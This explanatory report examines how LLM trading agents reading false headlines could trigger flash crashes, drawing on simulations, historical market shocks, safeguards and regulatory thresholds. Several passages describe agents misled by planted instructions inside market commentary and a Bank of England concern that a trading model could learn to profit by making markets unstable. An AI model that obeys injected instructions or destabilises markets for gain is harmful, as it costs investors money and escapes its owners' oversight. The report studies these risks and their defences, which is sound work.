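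The limit thus saves $360 when the report is false and costs $4,140 when it is true. With these numbers, it saves money on average only if more than 92% of such reports are false. The limit is easier to justify for an agent that trades with borrowed money. Wang and Saxena's agent typically committed about $16,000 after one false report, out of $20,000 in buying power, $10,000 of it borrowed. A size limit would also contain the damage from planted instructions or a software fault, which a second news source would not prevent.

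## How errors by many traders add up to a crash

A single agent that sells 300 shares on a false report barely moves the share price of most companies. A thousand agents may do no more harm than one if half wrongly sell while the other half wrongly buy, because their orders largely match each other. They move the price when they make the same mistake at about the same time.

### When errors cancel

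Suppose that each of N agents trades somewhat more or somewhat less than it should. Let σ² (sigma squared) be the variance of one agent's error, a measure of how widely the errors scatter. Let ρ (rho) be the average correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use this formula:

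variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks (1 − ρ)σ²/N towards zero but leaves ρσ² unchanged. With 400 agents, σ² = 1 and unrelated errors, the variance of the average error is 1/400, or 0.0025. With ρ = 0.3, it is 0.7/400 + 0.3, or 0.30175, about 120 times as large. Averaging across these 400 agents reduces error only about as much as averaging across three or four independent ones.

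If one unit of error is 100 shares, the typical error of the whole group is about 2,000 shares when the errors are unrelated and about 22,000 shares when ρ is 0.3. At a price impact of one cent per 1,000 shares, these errors would move the price by about 2 cents and 22 cents respectively. The gap widens as the group grows. With 100 times as many agents, the typical total error is ten times as large if the errors are unrelated and 100 times as large if they are correlated.

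The correlation ρ between the agents' errors is an average over many situations. Even if those errors are usually unrelated, a convincing hoax makes nearly every agent that reads it err in the same direction. An attack therefore depends more on whether the agents read the same text than on whether they reason similarly.

### How alike the models are

Ross and colleagues measured ρ by giving seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the price and the share's true value, then compared what was left. They treated this remainder as the error, although it could include sensible reactions to other information, such as analysts' views.

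Pairs of models that scored higher on general tests made more strongly correlated errors. Whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging over more models could not reduce the variance below 0.010, about half the 0.021 of a single model, which implies a ρ of nearly 0.5. The evidence for the effect of capability is weaker than 21 independent observations would be, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models, each of which appears in six pairs. The most capable model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind the best models of December 2026.

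Other work also finds that a group of AI agents can act like a smaller number of independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) found that ten language-model forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Reading the same text can also make agents' judgments more alike. *Fin-Bias* (2026) found that language models agreed more with analysts' investment ratings when the text they were given included those ratings, and many models averaged above 90% on its measure of herding.

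Similar decisions by many traders need not destabilize a market, and they can keep prices accurate when the traders have sound information. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which a share's true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. It contained a market maker, traders who bought and sold at random, and a varying proportion of AI agents that received a rough estimate of the true value. The more AI agents took part, the closer the price stayed to the true value, as one would expect of traders with a good estimate.

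The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. When AI agents made up the whole market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. All the agents' orders had pushed the price towards the true value when the commentary was mixed and neutral, but the misleading comments reduced that share to 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

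The comments also included instructions to trade on the lower estimate, so the test combined false information with planted instructions. It ran only three times per setting, and each market used a single AI model. Mixing models would probably not have helped much, because all the agents would still have read the same comments.

### What three models did with a false headline

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena measured how real models decide, then simulated a market with agents that decide the same way. They used three fast, inexpensive models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

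Each model received 108 descriptions of a market, three times each. Each description gave recent prices and the agent's position, which was always 300 shares, either just bought or held at a 3% loss. The price had changed by between −6% and +6% over the past five minutes. Half of the descriptions also included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. The model could buy, sell or hold.

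The researchers also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real prices, each with its original source. The table shows how often each model sold.

| False report | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC investigation (invented) | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet, 2013 | Under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon explosion, 2023 | Under 4% | 99% | 90% |
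| Fake Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

When the models sold in response to the SEC report, they sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares. In the earlier tests on GPT-4o-mini, an SEC investigation changed only 29% of decisions. The models differ, but the GPT-4o-mini agent also usually had no shares to sell, while these agents always owned some.

Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on the Associated Press and Pentagon reports, and its stated reason was nearly always that the report needed confirmation. It did not apply this caution to the Emulex release, which looked like an ordinary company announcement.

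Gemini's results show that tests on famous hoaxes can be misleading. The Associated Press tweet in the table referred to "the President". When the researchers restored Barack Obama's name, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. Gemini had apparently recognized the event from its training data, and it could not recognize a new hoax that way.

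Without a headline, Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases where the price fell 6% and its position was already losing money. Gemini sometimes sold in that situation too, but it often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares.

### From 400 decisions to a crash

In the simulated market, a single stock worth exactly $100 a share trades for an hour. Its price follows the price-impact formula, with a λ of 4 cents per 100 shares that can rise fivefold when prices swing. Value traders, who know what the stock is worth, buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100.

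Each AI agent holds 300 shares and decides once every four minutes, at staggered times. Wang and Saxena chose this interval because TradingAgents, the most popular academic design, took at least that long per decision when they ran it. Ten minutes into the hour, the false SEC report reaches 14 out of 15 agents, matching the proportion of academic designs Wang and Saxena reviewed that read news. The agents then buy, sell or hold as often as the real models did in the same situation.

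Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a price fall to at least 5% below the true value. When agents used DeepSeek's decisions, one false headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. The crash rates for the other two models were within eight percentage points of these. With 300 or more agents, every run produced a crash with all three models.

The headline lowers the price by about 9.6% with just 400 agents holding 300 shares each. In the same market, a program that sells the same total, 120,000 shares, over ten minutes lowers the price by only 2.6%.

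The speed of selling explains much of the difference. The program sells 200 shares a second, and the value traders buy that many once the price is $2.50 too low, so the price stops falling there. The roughly 373 agents that receive the headline sell 112,000 shares within four minutes, or about 467 a second. The value traders match that rate only when the price is $5.83 too low.

The rest of the fall probably comes from the size of the orders. Each agent sells 300 shares at once, which lowers the price by 12 cents in a calm market and up to 60 cents in a nervous one. If several such orders arrive within a few seconds, the price drops by dollars before the value traders can respond. When Wang and Saxena had each of 200 agents split its sale into four equal orders, the headline no longer caused crashes, though it still caused a crash in every run with 400 agents.

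The price recovered within minutes as the value traders kept buying, but by then the agents had sold most of their owners' shares too cheaply. With 400 agents, the owners ended up 5.2% worse off than if they had kept their shares.

The researchers had Luna make live decisions in the simulated market to check that the measured percentages were a fair substitute for the model. In this test, the agents' own sales had already moved the prices it was given. The market crashed as often as before, in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and all five with 400.

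### Agents that sell because others did

A false headline can also affect programs that never read it but sell when the price falls. They can keep selling even after a spokesman has denied the report, because the price really has fallen.

Wang and Saxena tested this second stage by leaving out the headline and having an outside program sell shares. The program that lowers the price by 2.6% on its own lowered it by 6.7% with 400 DeepSeek agents in the market. A larger program, which sells 220,000 shares in five minutes, lowered the price by 9.2% on its own and by 17.3% with the agents. Luna agents did not deepen either fall because they did not trade on price changes alone. So a model that holds after a fall can start a crash by believing a headline, but it does not deepen a crash that others started.

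The larger program caused a deeper fall, of 35.9%, when the DeepSeek agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes. The value traders had bought fewer of the shares from one round of sales before the next round began.

### Safeguards in the simulation

Wang and Saxena then gave the 400 agents three safeguards, none of which relies on the language model. The order freeze stops all new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. The loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% and caps its holdings at 300 shares. The second-source check lets an agent act on a headline only if another source confirms it. The table shows the average deepest fall when DeepSeek made the decisions.

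| Safeguard | False headline | Smaller selling program | Larger selling program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit that halts trading | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second-source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The second-source check worked perfectly against the headline because the researchers assumed that no second source would repeat it. That assumption is optimistic, since Bloomberg and Dow Jones both carried the fake Vinci release. When the check failed for a random half of the 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs. The check also doesn't stop agents that sell because the price is falling.

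The order freeze was the most effective single safeguard against the three shocks taken together, because it responds to a fall in price whatever the cause. But it also caused false alarms: in an hour without any shock, it halted DeepSeek's agents 0.6 times on average and Gemini's 2.4 times, because Gemini's agents traded more and moved the price more.

A stop-loss at 3%, by contrast, made matters far worse. It sells the agent's shares, whereas under the loss limit in the table the agent keeps them and stops trading. With stop-losses, 400 of 450 shocks turned into price falls of more than half. The first automatic sales lowered the price enough to trigger more, which triggered still more. A stop-loss may protect an investor if nobody else uses one, but it doesn't protect 400 investors who all sell at nearly the same price.

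Wang and Saxena tested whether freezing orders traps investors when bad news is true by cutting the share's true value by 8%. Without safeguards, the agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners did worse than if they had kept their shares. With the order freeze and loss limit, the price settled almost exactly at the new value. Selling early on true bad news saved a single agent $4,600 in the earlier example, but it works much less well when hundreds of agents try it together.

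The researchers also added the trading pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks. Trading stops for five minutes if the price stays for 15 seconds at a limit 5% away from its average over the previous five minutes. Trading never paused in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' sales arrived over several minutes, so the average fell along with the price, and the lower limit fell too. Once the average is down to $96, the lower limit is $91.20. The limits reduced the fall somewhat, to 8.2% with 400 DeepSeek agents. The real Vinci hoax set off pauses in Paris, but that fall was about twice as large.

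The academic designs offer little of this protection. Wang and Saxena rated all 15 designs in their review on four abilities: anticipating a crash, reacting quickly, limiting losses and recovering afterwards. No design earned full credit on any of the four, and 39 of the 60 ratings were zero. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to respond.

Some released code also lacks safeguards described in its paper. For example, the QuantAgent paper includes a risk-monitoring agent and a stop-loss, but the code has neither. None of the seven programs with released code can place an order by itself, so whoever connects one to a broker could still add the missing limits. Conventional trading firms must already have similar safeguards. American rules require brokers to block orders above preset limits, and European rules require trading firms to be able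 to cancel all their open orders at once.

The Business Times reports in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* that the Bank of England is studying, with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank, whether AI agents herd and whether officials need circuit breakers or kill switches that could stop trading across the whole market. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, November 2026) reported a similar warning from Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, who added that agents might collude and make it harder for others to trade.

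### Less similar agents

The simulated agents all own the same number of shares, follow the same model and work at the same pace. Wang and Saxena relaxed these assumptions one at a time, again using DeepSeek's decisions except where they mixed models.

| Change to the simulation | Runs that crash, 200 agents | Runs that crash, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
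| Five types of investor | 4% | 100% |
| Headline reaches half of the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Each sale divided into four orders | 0% | 100% |
| Each agent decides every 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% |

Mixing models made almost no difference because all three sell when they read this headline. Giving the agents different investing styles helped more, since those told to act as buy-and-hold or value investors kept their shares. Most changes only raised the number of agents needed to cause a crash. Varying the agents' timing protected the market best, but 600 agents still crashed it in 97% of runs.

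Real agents may vary much more in their timing, because four minutes is only the time one popular design needs to reach a decision, and its owner may run it less often. If the 400 agents each checked the news once a day, spread evenly over a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, they would sell about five shares a second. In the simulated market, the value traders would buy that many with the price only six cents too low. The hoax would probably also be exposed before most of the agents had read it. A crash of this kind therefore requires agents that watch the news continuously.

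The best record of how agents using the same model trade with real money comes from a company that ran them. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 accounts that traded 12 cryptocurrency tokens for three weeks in early 2026. All used the same Chinese model, Qwen3-235B, and made a decision about every five minutes, close to the pace in the simulation. Their owners gave them different settings and instructions.

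On March 1, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour, which shows that agents with the same model can rush into one asset together. The company also counted 3,878 sell cascades, but it defined a cascade as at least ten accounts selling within ten minutes, a low bar given that ten accounts are only 0.3% of the total. Moreover, 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods that contained both buying and selling, so the agents usually did not all trade in the same direction. The record does not include a test with a false report, which would have given all the agents the same reason to sell.

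A mixture of models is also less reassuring than it seems, because one model can still place most of the orders. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, built small markets with five agents from each of three model families: Llama, Qwen and Mistral. When they added explanations to a factual announcement of job cuts, Mistral's share of the orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4% as the other models traded less, and the group as a whole switched from selling to buying. An attacker might therefore be able to influence which models trade on a false report by changing its wording. However, these were small models, and the effect of a given wording varied from event to event.

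The same paper cites an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which AI agents relied more on their own information and herded less than financial professionals had. Herding in this kind of experiment means copying other participants' choices, so agents that don't herd can still all be misled by the same headline.

### What a deep market changes

The simulated market is thin, so selling $12 million of shares in ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. That might be realistic for a small company but not for Apple. Wang and Saxena also tried markets two, five and ten times as deep, with more value traders and a smaller price impact. The number of agents needed to cause a crash rose roughly in proportion to depth. At five times the depth, crashing the market in every run took 1,500 agents, about 1% of the agent accounts Robinhood had reported by September.

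Causing a crash would be harder than the comparison with Robinhood suggests, because each simulated agent holds $30,000 of the same share and sells all of it. The researchers did not test a market 100 times as deep, but the same arithmetic suggests that a 5% fall there would require sales of about 9.6 million shares in four minutes. That would take 32,000 agents, about a fifth of Robinhood's agent accounts, each with $30,000 in the same company. A false report about a small company popular with these customers is a much more plausible threat.

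Doubling the number of value traders prevented every crash in simulations with 200 agents, but none in simulations with 400. Unlike real investors, the simulated value traders know the share is worth $100 and never doubt it. Real investors who see an alarming report and a falling price may wait for a denial or sell as well. On the other hand, the simulation includes nobody who looks into the report, finds it is false and buys heavily.

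A crash in one company's shares also does not mean that the whole market will fall. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated a market of 20 large American companies, with AI agents managing 5% of its value for ordinary investors. The price drop in this model grows with the square root of the amount sold, so doubling the selling makes the drop about 1.4 times as large. The agents also adjust their holdings instead of selling everything. When false pessimism reached every agent for five days, the index fell by about 1.2%.

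In Kohli's model, using several AI providers helps only if the false information reaches just one of them. When it reached only the largest provider, with 80% of the agents, the index fell by 1.05%. When it reached only one of ten equal-sized providers, the index fell by 0.19%. If every provider's agents read the same false report, as they would with a story on a major news service, dividing the agents among more providers made no real difference.

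Kohli found that the agents' opinions mostly moved money from one company to another. Large falls in the whole index came mainly from automatic rules that reduce risk when prices swing or losses mount, because these rules made many agents sell at the same time. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents managing 10% of the market deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points. Varying the rules between agents, spreading sales over several days and limiting the agents' share of trading together reduced this extra fall to 2.5 points.

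These figures assume far more money than AI agents are likely to control today. Even 5% of the S&P 500's value in 2023 would be about $1.75 trillion, or nearly $12 million for each of 150,000 accounts. The model also uses one-day steps, so it cannot show a ten-minute crash. It does suggest that to cause a market-wide fall, an attacker would need a report alarming enough to make prices swing and a large amount of money managed under similar rules that sell when prices swing.

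## How severe and lasting the damage could be

When a share falls 10% and recovers within the hour, the people who sold at the bottom lose roughly what the people who bought from them gain. A brief fall becomes a catastrophe only if it has effects that the recovery does not undo. Investors who trade with borrowed money may have to sell, a firm that others rely on to trade may fail, or attacks may become so frequent that people stop trading.

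### How a brief fall could do lasting harm

Suppose a fund puts up $10 million, borrows $40 million and buys $50 million of shares. The lender requires the fund's own stake, meaning the value of the shares minus the debt, to stay at or above 15% of the value of the shares. After a fall, the fund must sell shares worth

forced sale = V − E/m

where V is the new value of the shares, E is the fund's remaining stake and m is the minimum, here 0.15. An 8% fall cuts V to $46 million and E to $6 million, so the fund must sell $6 million of shares. If the price then recovers, the fund has missed a gain of about $520,000 on those shares, which it can survive. A 20% fall wipes out its whole $10 million. If the lender sells the shares at that point, a recovery an hour later comes too late.

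Forced sales also lower the price, so other indebted investors may have to sell too, much as stop-losses triggered one another in Wang and Saxena's simulation. Whether this happens depends partly on how often lenders check the price. A lender that values the shares at the end of each day will not react to a fall that lasts ten minutes, but crypto exchanges check continuously and sell automatically.

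A trading firm can fail because its own software traded badly or because its customers cannot pay what they owe. Other market makers can usually take over its business. It would be much harder to replace a clearing house, which steps between the buyer and the seller of each trade and guarantees that both get what they agreed. If a clearing house ran out of money, even traders who had made no mistake might not receive what they were owed.

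Repeated attacks would do their damage more slowly. A market maker that cannot tell whether an alarming headline is true protects itself by offering worse prices until it knows. If false alarms came every week, ordinary investors would keep getting these worse prices, and some would trade less or leave. With fewer orders waiting in the order book, the next false report would move prices further. But traders would also learn to ignore alarming headlines, which would weaken each new hoax and slow the market's response to real bad news. The famous hoaxes were mostly years apart, so they do not show which effect would be stronger.

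### Four real shocks

The following shocks show what a given amount of bad or forced trading does to a market, whatever the reason for it. None of them came from false information fed to a trading algorithm.

| Shock | Cause | Loss | Duration | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | Old code left on one server | Over $460 million | About 45 minutes | Trading went on, but the firm needed a rescue |
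| Energobank, February 2015 | Malware, according to investigators the bank hired | $3.2 million, by the bank's count | 14 minutes | Exchange rate calmed within the 14 minutes |
| Citigroup, May 2022 | A trader's typing error | $48 million, plus fines | 14 minutes | Share indices dipped for a few minutes |
| Crypto markets, October 2025 | Tariff news, then automatic sales | $5 billion to $19 billion of positions closed | Hours | Partial, and too late for those whose positions had closed |

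Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician copied new software to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 and that no longer kept count of the shares it had already traded. The old code turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

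Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Because these positions nearly balanced, Knight did not push the whole market far in either direction, although individual stock prices jumped.

Knight itself fared worse. Its shares fell 32% that day and 63% the next, according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012). A group of investors put in $400 million for stock convertible into 73% of the company, the Associated Press (2012) reported. Customers also left, and Gandel (2012), in *Trading plummets at Knight Capital*, reported that volume on one of the firm's trading systems fell 44% in August. In 2013 Knight merged with another trading firm. A company with a tenth of the market thus came close to bankruptcy without a wider crisis, though nobody can say what would have happened without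 the investors' money.

The Energobank case comes closest to an attack on trading. On February 27, 2015, orders for more than $500 million went out in the name of this regional Russian bank. Only about $159 million in purchases and $94 million in sales were executed. The exchange rate, which had been steady at 60 to 62 rubles per dollar, swung between 55 and 66. *Analysis of Attacks Against Trading and Bank Card Systems*, a report by Group-IB, a security firm working for the bank, concludes that criminals had hacked the bank five months earlier and placed the orders.

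Russia's central bank, by contrast, found no evidence of manipulation and thought traders' mistakes could explain the swings, according to Bloomberg (2016). Group-IB conceded that many in the market also blamed a simple mistake. If Group-IB is right, the hackers broke into the trading system rather than misleading it. They apparently earned nothing, while other traders could buy dollars at 59.07 rubles and sell them 51 seconds later at 62.35, a gain of over 5%. The security company ESET, which helped with the investigation, suggested on its blog WeLiveSecurity (2016) that the criminals might have placed bets elsewhere or only been practising.

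The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a ruling by Britain's markets regulator, describes a London trader at Citigroup who meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed the amount into the field for the number of units, creating a basket worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls stopped $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to a program designed to sell gradually over the day, which had sold $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes after placing it.

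Within five minutes of the start, an index of continental European shares stood just over 4% below its previous close. Some of that fall may have come before the order. Even so, $1.4 billion of sales seems to have moved the overall market more than Knight's $6.65 billion of long and short positions did, as one would expect if prices respond to net order flow. The day was a public holiday in Britain, so there were probably fewer buyers than usual. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the PRA, which supervises British banks, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

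The crypto crash of October 10, 2025 began with true news, President Trump's announcement of an additional 100% tariff on China. The S&P 500 also fell, by 2.7%, according to Galaxy's *Crypto’s Most Violent Flash Crash Yet*. Insights4vc's *Inside the $19B Flash Crash* reports that Bitcoin lost about 14% in the worst phase and some smaller coins lost 40% to 80%.

Borrowing probably explains much of the difference. When a customer's collateral no longer covers a position, the exchange closes it, which in a falling market means selling. CoinGecko counts over $19 billion in closed positions, including $3.21 billion in a single minute. Coin Metrics' *The Great De-Leveraging* counts just over $5 billion for the day, about 17 times the usual amount. Both figures measure the size of the positions, so customers' own losses were smaller.

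That day, USDe, a token designed to be worth a dollar, fell to 65 cents on the exchange Binance while still trading at a dollar on most other exchanges. The law firm Seward & Kissel points out that the price used to decide which accounts to close came from a single source, and that an index of several exchanges might have led to a different outcome. USDe regained its value soon afterwards, according to Bloomberg's *Third-Largest Stablecoin Briefly Loses Dollar Peg in Crypto Rout* (2025), but accounts the exchange had already closed did not reopen. The industry still disagrees about the cause. The head of the rival exchange OKX blamed Binance's marketing for making an ordinary fall much worse.

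### What the safeguards can and cannot stop

Exchanges, brokers and clearing houses all have ways to limit a market shock, but none of them checks whether the information an order is based on is true.

Mary Schapiro, who headed the SEC in 2012, credited pauses in the trading of single stocks with limiting the damage from Knight's orders, according to CMS's *SEC* (2012). A pause gives people time to call a spokesman or find the faulty server. It cannot stop a fall gradual enough to stay within the limits, as in Wang and Saxena's simulation, and it cannot stop trading on a rival exchange, as in the Vinci case. It also helps little if doubts last longer than the pause, as they might after a rumor about a bank's solvency.

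**Market-wide halts.** American exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, and again at 13%. At 20% they close for the day. The false report of explosions at the White House lowered the index by 1%, so a hoax would have to cause a fall seven times as large to trigger the first halt. The halts do not apply to currencies or crypto, where two of the four shocks took place.

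Exchanges can cancel trades at prices that are obviously wrong. After Knight's malfunction, the New York Stock Exchange examined trading in about 140 stocks and cancelled trades in six. Knight's trades in the other stocks stood. A trader misled by a false headline into selling 1% too cheaply therefore gets nothing back. Cancelling more trades would harm others, such as someone who bought the underpriced shares in good faith and has already resold them.

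Since 2011, an SEC rule has required brokers to block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. Knight Capital had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but nobody had connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about the faulty code before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

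Citigroup's trader saw a window with 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling, and overrode every warning that a trader could override. A final window showed the total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". This is discouraging for any plan that relies on customers to approve each trade an AI agent makes. Citigroup's London desk had no fixed limit on the size of a whole basket, though its New York desk had had one since 2013.

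Even a perfect broker check would let through a normal-sized order from a misled program. Each broker also sees only its own customers' orders, so it could not tell if programs at five other brokers were selling the same share.

A clearing house asks traders for a deposit, called margin, and demands more when prices move against them. If a trading firm cannot pay, the clearing house uses that firm's deposit first and then a fund to which all its members contribute. This can prevent one failure from causing others. But a demand for more margin arrives just after prices have fallen, and a firm without spare cash has to sell something to meet it, which can push prices down further.

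As a last resort, crypto exchanges close the positions of winning customers when losing customers cannot cover their debts. Seward & Kissel warns that a trader who bet correctly on a fall can lose the position this way. This is especially harmful if the bet was a hedge, because the trader's other holdings are then unprotected. The firm also notes that a stop-loss order may fail if market makers have withdrawn and nobody is buying.

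### What officials fear

Officials are mostly concerned about forced sales. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes how firms using similar models or data could build up similar positions with borrowed money and then all have to sell in a crisis. Each sale may be sensible for the firm making it, but no firm takes into account what happens when everyone sells. If this happened in the government bond market, companies and households could find it harder or more expensive to borrow.

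The Bank of England also raises the possibility that a trading model could learn that it earns more when markets are under stress, and begin to act in ways that make stress more likely. Simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji give a small-scale example of algorithms profiting from instability, in which simulated speculators learned to inflate prices and sell to trend-followers.

The evidence behind these concerns is thin. According to the Bank, people in the industry named herding and market concentration as the top risks of generative AI in capital markets, but this comes from an International Monetary Fund survey of their opinions. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms, only 2% of AI uses were fully autonomous. The Bank also gives reasons why AI might calm markets. Better risk management could leave fewer indebted firms exposed to a sudden fall. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates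 financial regulators internationally, has suggested that more customized investments could make investors' holdings less alike.

The Bank's position has since hardened. In April 2026 it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was waiting to see what happened, and said it was simulating herding, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). In the June speech, Breeden said that the existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a person could not realistically approve everything an agent does. Seers (2026) called this a potential shift, after the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. Also in June, the Financial Stability Board opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI.

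But Breeden's most pressing concern, ahead of trading agents, was AI's rapidly improving ability to carry out cyberattacks. Breeden wants authorities to treat simultaneous disruption at several firms as more likely than before, and asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic services, as Ukraine arranged in 2022. This ranking seems right, because an attack that stops banks from making payments can work without deceiving traders.

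### When harm counts as catastrophic

AI companies and lawmakers have set thresholds for catastrophe, though they did not design them with falls in share prices in mind. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In May 2026, when OpenAI announced a second framework for legal requirements, it wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

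California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, sets a much lower threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. Knight's loss was less than half of that dollar amount, and Citigroup's was about a twentieth.

A fall in share prices does not count towards the billion dollars in property damage. The law's text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in the AI-law database AGORA, states that "the loss of value of equity" is not damage to or loss of property. Under this law, even a trillion-dollar stock-market crash would not be catastrophic by itself. The exclusion mentions only equity, so losses in bonds, currencies or crypto might count. An earlier draft, which a committee of the California State Assembly analyzed, referred to damage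 to "rights in money or property", which sounds broader than the final wording.

To qualify under the law, a model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escape the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft. An agent misled by a fake press release into selling shares does none of these things, though a model that broke into a bank's trading system on its own might qualify.

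It makes sense to leave out share prices, because brief swings would otherwise count as severe damage. The Associated Press hoax took $136.5 billion off the S&P 500 on paper, and the false tariff headline caused a $2.4 trillion swing, several times OpenAI's threshold, that lasted ten minutes. But leaving out equity entirely ignores real losses, such as those of a pension fund that had to sell at the bottom. A better measure for markets would count the losses that people and firms still have after prices recover, plus the cost to companies that could not raise money in the meantime.

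### The case against catastrophe, and the attacker who wants one

Sceptics have a strong case that such attacks would do little lasting damage. The price moves in the flash crash of 2010 and the hoaxes since 2013 largely reversed within hours, because a share that is obviously too cheap attracts buyers. Large markets can also absorb a lot of bad trading. Knight Capital built up $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, and American shares kept trading. In October 2025, crypto exchanges forcibly closed more bets in one day than ever before, and no major bank failed.

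An attacker seeking profit also has little to gain from a market collapse. A short seller needs an open exchange to buy the shares back and a solvent broker to pay out the profits. A systemic crisis threatens both and guarantees an investigation.

However, the sceptics rely on a short record of past shocks. If one shock in 20 caused lasting damage, there would still be about a 60% chance that ten independent shocks caused none (0.95^10 ≈ 0.6). Past recoveries therefore show that lasting damage is not the usual outcome, but there have been too few shocks to show that it is very rare.

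A market's size also protects it less than it seems to, because the number of buyers varies from hour to hour. Citigroup's accidental sales were tiny compared with the value of European shares, yet they coincided with a fall across the continent on a quiet morning. An attacker seeking profit may also cause more damage than intended. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, increasing the number of agents from 100 to 200 changed crashes from rare to very likely. An outsider could not know how many agents would read a false report.

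The arguments about profit do not apply to an attacker who wants disruption. This attacker, whether a person or a state, can wait for a day when prices are already falling and indebted funds are close to their limits, and can try again if the first attempt fails. The attack need not be expensive for the attacker. If Group-IB's account is correct, the Energobank hackers placed half a billion dollars of orders at the bank's expense.

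This makes catastrophe more plausible, but still not easy to cause. The Syrian Electronic Army took control of one of the most trusted news accounts in the world and caused a 1% fall that lasted minutes. An attacker with such abilities might do more harm by disabling an exchange or a payment system. Kohli's simulation also suggests that false pessimism among AI agents alone would lower the whole index only slightly.

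The danger is greatest where positions are funded with borrowed money, software closes them within seconds, and nobody can quickly disprove a rumor. Crypto lending already meets the first two conditions, and a rumor that a large lender or a dollar-linked token lacks reserves could be hard to disprove quickly. The stock market would become more like this if AI agents came to manage a large share of it with borrowed money.

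## Reconstructing a crash from order records

When a price collapses and recovers within minutes, investigators need to work out who was buying and selling, in what sequence, and whether any of the orders were deceptive. For this they need an audit trail, a time-stamped record of every order, change, cancellation and trade, linked to the firm or customer behind it. A list of completed trades would omit a spoofer's deceptive orders, because the spoofer cancels them before anyone accepts them.

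The most closely studied case is the flash crash of May 6, 2010. Investigators eventually identified a trader who had been spoofing for hours that day, and he pleaded guilty. Researchers still disagree about whether his orders contributed much to the crash.

### Rebuilding the order book

Investigators begin by choosing a time window. In the crash of May 6, 2010, the steep part of the fall lasted from 2:41 to 2:45:28 p.m. New York time. A window that short leaves out a very large sale that began at 2:32 and deceptive orders that were in the order book from 12:17 to 2:40. Investigators also need comparison days, because something that also happened on days without a crash is a poor explanation for one. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) compared May 6 with August 9, 2011, which was similarly tense, and with the trading days of the preceding month.

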